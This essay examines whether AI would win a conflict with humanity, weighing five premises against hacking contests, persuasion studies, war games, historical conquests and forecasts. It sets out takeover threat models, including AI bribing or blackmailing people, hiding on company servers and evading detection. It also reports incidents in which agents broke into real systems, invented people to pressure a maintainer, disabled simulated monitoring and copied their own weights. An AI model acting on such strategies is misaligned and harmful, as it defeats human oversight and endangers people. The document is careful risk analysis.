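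### Premise 1: superior skills

MIRI's essay *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". In the online discussion, a critic objects that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics and writing code. A defender agrees that the wording is exaggerated. By the defender's count, Go programs took about 8 years to go from playing at all to vastly outstripping people, and chess programs took about 40 years to go from human-level play to seriously superhuman play. Both sides accept that AI can go far beyond human ability.

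Barak and Edelman make a more specific objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, engineering and at least some parts of science, but doubt it would gain a comparable advantage in manipulating people or in long-term strategy. As an example, they say that a person's greater intelligence can be of little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone.

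They also think long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. About 35% of ten-step attempts would succeed, but only about 0.5% of fifty-step attempts would, so the system would have very few successes to learn from. In chess, a program can go back to an earlier position and try again, which is usually impossible in the real world.

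This difficulty is greatest for a system that learns only from final results. A system could also learn about planning from human writing, or divide a long plan into stages it can check separately. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and AI systems can now complete much longer tasks. But even METR's longest time horizon, 27 hours of human work, is far shorter than a campaign lasting years.

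### Premise 2: what decides the contest

AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that intelligence gives power, as it did when people came to dominate chimpanzees. Barak and Edelman think much of this power comes from passing on knowledge. In their example, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, not because he was smarter.

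If people's power comes largely from shared knowledge, one brilliant mind might not be very powerful by itself. But shared knowledge could favour AI too. AI systems can start from what people have already written down, and *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* imagines a thousand copies of an AI sharing their memories and skills directly.

Barak and Edelman's main objection is that greater intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Better computers have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but for dates far enough ahead, even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, so an AI might be a far better engineer than a human but only a slightly better chief executive.

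As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive test scores of Swedish men. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence about superintelligence because they cover only the human range, and because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts. A planner also may not need to see far ahead if it can respond to each surprise better than its opponent. Stockfish, for example, recalculates its plans after every move.

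MIRI's argument also relies more on technology than on long-range forecasting, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at engineering. The disagreement then depends partly on how much AI's faster thinking would speed up the development of weapons and other technology.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that even a superintelligence would need experiments to design a fusion power plant. If experiments take 10% of the time in a typical project and can't be sped up, even instant thinking would make the project only ten times faster, and the thousand years of progress that separate the two armies would take a century. If experiments took 0.1% of the time, the same progress would take a year.

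MIRI accepts that thinking 10,000 times faster would not make technology advance 10,000 times faster. It expects a superintelligence to run fewer tests by planning and simulating them carefully, as designers of space probes do, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. Nobody knows how much time this would save, but a lead much shorter than a thousand years could be enough to win.

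Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they object that risk depends on power rather than intelligence, and that people have long increased their own capabilities by using tools. They also think AI won't become dramatically better than people at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion, because both involve too much unavoidable error. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of an interview with Kapoor, even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to use power in the real world.

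This objection is strongest against the argument from Stockfish, which infers victory directly from skill. It is weaker against Karnofsky's version, because he expects people to make those choices, with companies letting AI systems help run businesses, vehicles and perhaps weapons because it is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their work. So when they expect people to stay in control, they are not predicting what would happen if someone did build a superintelligence.

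### Premise 3: starting resources

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared a fight between humanity and an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He concluded that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replies that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that people would have a similar advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early. They would have the world's armies, while the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. He adds that it would be hard for the AI to use its intelligence to stop a missile aimed at its servers.

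*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that AlphaZero would very likely win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. But it also estimates that playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's rating from 3500 to about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily.

Leela, which uses similar methods, has since done far better than that when playing without its queen, but some handicaps are still too large for any player to overcome.

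Chess also leaves out things that could help the more intelligent side. Both players see the whole board, the pieces never change sides, and nobody can invent a new piece. titotal agrees that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the smarter side in a real conflict. Some of his readers add that a superintelligence would not reveal itself while it was weak. MIRI similarly writes that it "will not offer a fair fight", and expects it to become indispensable or undetectable before it strikes.

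These differences weaken both titotal's comparison and the argument from Stockfish. Chess results can't show how much an advantage in deception or invention is worth when one side starts with nearly everything.

People could also use deception, for example by setting traps to see whether an AI would try to seize power. MIRI doubts people could fool a superintelligence for long, because it would notice contradictions. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic modified its Claude model to treat every request as if the answer involved the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude sometimes noticed that its answers didn't make sense and tried to correct them. But noticing an obvious error in one's own answers is much easier than detecting a carefully planned trap.

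Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the main server sites if the threat became obvious. In his scenario, AI systems avoid this by first acquiring computers that people can't easily shut down. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or pretend to work normally on a company's computers while using them for something else. They could then earn money, build factories and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

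For this plan to work, the AI systems must stay hidden while people still control most resources. MIRI points out that a superintelligence could try many approaches at once and would need only one to succeed. If it tried ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of working, there would be an 89% chance that at least one worked. But if each plan also had a 10% chance of discovery, people would have a 65% chance of discovering at least one, perhaps in time to stop the others.

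### Premise 4: coordination and adaptation

MIRI doubts that discovering the danger would be enough to prevent it. A cautious developer might stop, but less cautious competitors could continue, and shutting AI systems down would become more disruptive as the economy came to depend on them. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together.

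People would also have AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman therefore think the right comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI for short-term tasks. They think a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers could compete with a company run entirely by AI. Short-term AI could also help people prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would make hacking harder.

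Chess partly supports this view. Carlsen would be about level with Stockfish if he followed the advice of his own copy, but he would contribute little himself. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, and that the human partner has probably become superfluous. The master in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* rejects the amateur's offer to play as a team for much the same reason, since explaining a question to the amateur would take longer than answering it himself.

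People would therefore need trustworthy AI assistants that were nearly as capable as the attacker. Barak and Edelman argue that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Their argument applies well to mathematical proofs but less well to long-term strategies, which they say nobody can assess with confidence before carrying them out.

The outcome may also depend on how long people have human-level AI before anyone builds superintelligence. Critics in the discussion of *The Problem* think a few years could make a large difference, because people could study the weaker systems, use them for safety research and have them guard against stronger ones. One critic estimates that a three-year period would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay replies that nobody can predict those years well, and that the hopeful scenarios could all fail for the same reasons.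 These estimates also include the chance that AI would try to take over, so they don't directly give its chance of winning if it tried.

Another advantage for developers is that they can repeatedly test exact copies of their systems, as the researchers who beat KataGo did with that program. MIRI objects that an AI might behave differently in a test than when it had a real chance to take over. A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* adds that a stronger player's weaknesses don't help an opponent who can't detect them. People have exploited a superhuman Go program, but only after a computer found the weakness for them.

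### Premise 5: one side

Karnofsky assumes this premise instead of arguing for it. He asks what would happen if people consistently built AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". Some people object that rival companies and governments would use their AI systems to keep one another in check. He replies that if the systems cooperate, the relevant comparison is between the total strength of AI and that of people. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why rivals' systems would cooperate.

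Suppose that AI systems control 80% of the world's military and economic strength, and people control the rest. If all the systems attack together, they have a 4-to-1 advantage. If a third of them side with humanity instead, the attackers have about 53% of the strength and the defenders 47%. Alliances could therefore matter more than the skill of any one system in determining whether AI is close to certain to win or only the favourite.

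Barak and Edelman expect a world in which all sides use advanced AI and no single system dominates. titotal suggests that people might defeat a more intelligent AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they could control. MIRI also recognises that AI systems could have conflicting goals, and says that a second superintelligence could threaten the first. It expects the first to eliminate its rivals if it can do so easily, which would require a large enough lead.

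Copies of the same model would probably have similar goals, so they might cooperate more easily than systems from different developers. The copies would likely share weaknesses too, so an exploit that worked against one might work against millions. Conflict between different AI systems could give people allies, but it could also destroy the power plants and farms that people need to survive.

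## Evidence that would bear on the claim about AI and humanity

Nobody can run a test contest between AI and humanity, but smaller events can make each of the five premises more or less believable. Almost any news about AI can look like support for the claim in hindsight, so it helps to write down in advance which results would count against it.

| Evidence | Premise it bears on | Result that would count against the claim |
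|---|---|---|
| Contests in single skills | AI has superior skills | AI matches the best people and then stays near their level for years |
| Contests with organised teams | People respond too weakly | Teams using older AI models hold off the newest model |
| Conduct in real systems | Skills, human response, AI acting as one side | Alert defenders stop nearly every attempt, even as models improve |
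| Material dependence | AI overcomes people's resources | Chips, power and repairs still need a large human workforce |
| War games | People respond too weakly | Teams playing humanity often win under rules that both camps accept |
| Historical conquests | Skill decides, and outweighs resources | A full list of small expeditions shows that most failed |
| Expert forecasts | All five | The forecasters with the best record on AI give low numbers |

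Some of the best-known evidence from 2026 is mainly about whether AI systems would start a conflict, not whether they would win it.

### Hacking contests

AI and people have competed directly in many hacking contests. Most are *capture-the-flag* events, in which teams break into specially prepared systems to find hidden pieces of text.

An AI team's ranking depends on who counts as a competitor. In one contest in early 2025, the best AI team finished in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered, but only in the top 13% of those that solved anything, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). In Cyber Apocalypse, a larger event, the better of two AI agents solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from the company behind that agent, nevertheless calls such contests "a solved game" for well-built agents, citing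 first places at several other events.

The NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 was a cleaner test because AI-assisted teams and human-only teams faced the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, although the best AI teams worked three to four times faster.

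Anyone who saw AI beat ordinary teams and inferred that it would also beat the best people would therefore have predicted the wrong winner. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a similar pattern, in which AI had its largest advantage on challenges of medium difficulty and senior people were ahead on the hardest.

These results go out of date quickly, so a weakness measured in 2025 may no longer exist. In April 2025, Claude could not solve a single challenge at PlaidCTF, a difficult hacking contest, according to Anthropic. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). The network imitates that of a company producing sensitive commercial research (AFP, *OpenAI models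 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

Cost matters too, because Karnofsky's version of the argument relies on there being many AIs. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and supporting software on the same new challenges that human teams had faced in a live contest. The best combination would have ranked second among the top ten human teams, for $96 in computing fees. At that price, a thousand copies would cost about $96,000, though adding copies would not help with a challenge that every copy fails.

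### Organised opponents

The prepared systems in most of these contests don't respond to attacks. A society under attack could repair its software, disconnect machines and warn others, so a contest against an organised team that does those things provides better evidence than many wins against individuals.

One of the contests Claude entered in March 2025 came closer to this. Teams defended a network for 16 hours against human attackers, and Claude, competing with college teams, came sixth of nine. That model is long out of date, and it was defending against humans, whereas the claim about humanity needs AI to win against human defenders.

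Human teams now use AI too. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a large 2026 hacking competition used AI agents. In *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 유 (2026) reports that an AI competitor came 18th in the general division at Codegate, a South Korean contest held in July, and that the choice of which AI models to combine largely decided who won. Results showing that AI beats people without AI are therefore becoming less relevant to a real conflict.

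Teams of humans and AI may do well because humans and AI have different weaknesses. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* found that some challenges that were hard for agents were manageable for people, and vice versa. In chess, by contrast, human partners eventually stopped improving the team's play.

A better test would run for weeks and have the newest model attack a realistic network. Specialists using last year's models would defend the network, and they could change it, disconnect it or call for help. If the defenders kept winning as both generations of models improved, that would be strong evidence against the premise that people respond too weakly. If they lost even with ample warning, that would support the claim far more than another AI win in a capture-the-flag contest would.

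### Persuasion, negotiation and hidden information

An AI system in a conflict would also have to recruit helpers, strike bargains and act without seeing everything its opponents do.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or the model. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. GPT-4 is an old model, but 64% falls short of dominance. The debates were short, and shifting someone's opinion on a policy question is much easier than persuading them to help an AI system against their own side.

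In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games with 82 people and scored an average of 25.8%, about twice the human average of 12.4%. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games to find out why it won, and reported the results in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They concluded that Cicero was better than people at strategy but still poor at deceiving and persuading them. Its opponents in 2022 apparently didn't notice that one player was a program. A more useful test of the claim about humanity would be a game in which the other six players know which one is the AI and can unite against it.

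Hidden information alone no longer stops AI from beating people. In Stratego, a board game about war, neither player can see which enemy piece is which. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota and colleagues (2025) describe a program, trained for a few thousand dollars, that beat one of the game's most successful players by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. But the program could practise against itself as often as its developers could afford because the rules of Stratego are fixed and known, and nobody can practise a war for control of the world that way.

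Forecasting contests directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI won't become dramatically better than people at predicting geopolitical events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared models with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The superforecasters had an error score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. The institute's trend line projected that models would catch up in about November 2026, so the October gap is weak evidence about the newest models. Results after models catch up will matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if models level off just past the superforecasters, but their objection will be much weaker if the error keeps falling, especially on questions about events a year or more ahead.

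### What models did in real systems

In 2026 AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, by Anthropic, describes four cases in which Claude models were doing security exercises that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case from July, in which agents took actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it.

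These incidents show that models can find and use real weaknesses over long stretches of work, between 10 and 34 hours in the Anthropic cases. This supports the skill premise better than a contest does, because nobody had designed the targets to be solvable. But the targets had no warning, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, so the incidents don't show that models can defeat a society that is defending itself, even on a small scale.

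The AISI case contains a little evidence about how humans respond. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but the unauthorised activity had started three days before that alert. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. More capable agents, or more of them, might have succeeded, though a second attempt would have faced people who knew what to look for.

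The two reports give mixed evidence on whether AI systems would act as one side. Anthropic found no attempt by any model to coordinate with another. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These agents cooperated without a human organiser, but they all had the same task, so this is little evidence about whether systems from rival companies, with different goals, would cooperate.

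Much of the follow-up work examines why the models attacked. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In October, AISI published its own study of the reasons for the attack. This research is evidence about how likely a conflict is to start, but it hardly bears on whether AI would win one, because a model that chooses not to attack may be just as capable of attacking.

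### The abilities a takeover would need

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities that could help AI systems escape human control. Two are persuasion and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what people believe and want. The incidents and laboratory experiments bear more directly on the other five.

| Capability | Evidence | What remains unknown |
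|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans | Models worked for 10 to 34 hours in the Anthropic incidents | Whether they could run a campaign lasting months |
| Deception | An agent invented people in the AISI incident | Whether this works on people who are on their guard |
| Awareness of their own situation | Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test | Why several treated the real internet as a simulation |
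| Evading oversight | Models have disabled simulated monitoring in laboratories | Whether they could evade real monitoring for long |
| Copying themselves and surviving | One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights | Whether copies could keep running while people tried to shut them down |

Bengio and colleagues stress that a system would have to combine several of these capabilities in the real world, in sequence and over a long period. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not do this, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. That reason is now partly out of date, since METR's longest time horizon had reached 27 hours by November.

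In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also said that current capabilities were insufficient for a loss of control. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

One long exercise that required all of the capabilities would be much stronger evidence for the claim than separate demonstrations of each. It would count against the claim if models kept improving at each capability but kept failing when they had to combine them.

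### What AI systems need from people

AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. An AI that wiped out those people would stop working once enough parts had failed, unless it had machines to do their work.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes a study he led on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether an attempt to cause extinction could succeed.

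They found that people are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. Even the use of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. But the team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Either would be immensely difficult, and the AI would need four things:

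- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, replied that once people had lost control to an AI, it could drive them extinct slowly and without advanced technology.

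Both can be right because they judge different contests. Vermeer's findings make a quick extinction look unlikely, but they bear much less on whether an AI could take control, keep people working for it and build replacements over decades. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence, and argue that evidence for one step towards any of these outcomes doesn't establish the whole path.

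How quickly AI could stop depending on people is important evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's total thinking capacity is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and argues that this would probably lead to very rapid industrial growth. Developers can increase thinking capacity by improving a program, but robots, mines and chip factories take time to build.

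If robots could do 1% of the physical work needed to keep AI systems running, and their share doubled every year, they could do all of it in a little under seven years. If their share doubled every three years, it would take about 20 years. The slower growth would give people much longer to notice and respond, and perhaps time to change their minds about building the robots.

The most informative measurements would be how long a large data centre and its power supply could run without anyone entering the buildings, and what share of a chip factory's repairs machines can do. If AI surpassed people at almost all mental work but data centres could still run unattended only for days and machines could do only a small percentage of the repairs, the premise that AI would overcome people's resources would look much weaker in the case of quick extinction, though not in the case of an AI that could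 pay or force people to work.

People also depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but be unable to manage without it. Regular shutdown drills would measure this dependence. If a hospital or power company ran for a week without its AI systems, that would be evidence that people could still use their advantage. Having to abandon the drill on the first morning would be evidence that the advantage had mostly gone.

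### War games and conquests

In a war game, people play the leaders of governments or companies and respond to events that the organisers describe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on 43 sessions, over four years, of a game called Intelligence Rising, in which players develop increasingly powerful AI. The organisers repeatedly saw players race each other.

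Games that simulate a superintelligence provide some evidence about how people might coordinate, but almost none about how powerful a superintelligence would be, because the organisers have to decide that before play begins. If the rules let an advanced system take over any computer, it will be able to do so in every game, whether or not a real system could. Two camps that disagree could learn more by writing the rules together and recording which rule decided each game.

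*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China with those of language models given the same scenario. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many individual actions. The models never played against the experts, so the study measures how similar their decisions were, not who would win.

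Historical conquests are contests with real consequences, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, collected some in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo argues that the invaders' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, and that a small force starting with very few resources can sometimes conquer a huge region.

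These cases are good evidence that the side with more people and wealth can lose. They also show that an invader can depend on the local population for food and labour and still take over. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies when he took the Aztec capital, and smallpox had already killed many of its defenders. The Inca empire had just fought a civil war. The comparison therefore supports the claim about AI mainly if people would be as divided as the Aztecs' neighbours were, or if the AI had an advantage as large as smallpox.

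Selection is also a problem here, as it was with the record of wars, because people don't pick famous conquests for being typical. The Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. A few spectacular successes show that such a conquest is possible, but they would support the claim that AI would *almost certainly* win only if they were typical of similar attempts.

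### What expert forecasts add

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

That reason concerns what AI systems would try to do. Still, as with the extinction forecast from MIRI's leaders, the chance of a takeover sets a minimum for AI's chance of winning if it tried. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22%. If he was right, AI's chance of winning a conflict it started was between 22% and 100%. He put the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so he regarded survival under AI control as about as likely as death.

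Other forecasters give much lower probabilities. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but barely changed their forecasts. Both also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The institute later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so their accuracy doesn't help us decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

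Forecasts from many experts are less informative than the same number of independent observations. The experts read the same papers, watch the same models and often rely on the same few arguments about what a superintelligence could do, so an error in one argument may affect every forecast. An expert's forecast is most informative when the expert knows something that isn't public, such as how an unreleased model behaves, or uses a method that has worked on similar questions. A useful survey would ask each expert about the five premises separately, and ask what result would change their mind.

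### How far the evidence should move a probability

The amount of evidence can mislead, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone assigns a 20% probability to the claim that AI systems of a certain kind would almost certainly win a conflict with humanity. Then a model passes a difficult hacking test.

Passing the test matters only as a sign that such systems are excellent hackers. Suppose the probability that they are excellent hackers is 90% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Suppose also that an excellent hacker passes the test 90% of the time and any other system 10% of the time. The probability of a pass is then 82% if the claim is true (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 42% if it is false (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1).

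Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of the claim by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 1.95. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.49, and the probability from 20% to 33%. Failing the test would have lowered the probability to 7%.

Suppose the model passes two more hacking tests. Once it is clear that the model is an excellent hacker, we learn almost nothing new from further passes. Three passes have a probability of 65.6% if the claim is true and 29.2% if it is false, a ratio of 2.25, compared with 1.95 for one pass. Treating the three tests as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.95 three times and raise the probability of the claim to 65%.

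| Evidence | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One hacking success | 33% |
| Three hacking successes, wrongly treated as independent | 65% |
| Three hacking successes, treated correctly | 36% |
| Three hacking successes and a chip factory that runs without people | 63% |

With these numbers, no amount of hacking evidence could raise the probability above 36%. The factory raises it much more because it is evidence about a different premise. The last row assumes that such a factory is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, however good the models are at hacking.

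News that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true should not change the claim's probability, however widely it is reported. For example, if a developer's next model has a 95% chance of beating its predecessor on a knowledge test in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1.

Evidence against the claim works the same way. Suppose human teams with older AI models then hold off the newest model for a month, an outcome with a 20% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The odds that the claim is true fall to a third of what they were, which takes its probability from 63% back to 36%.
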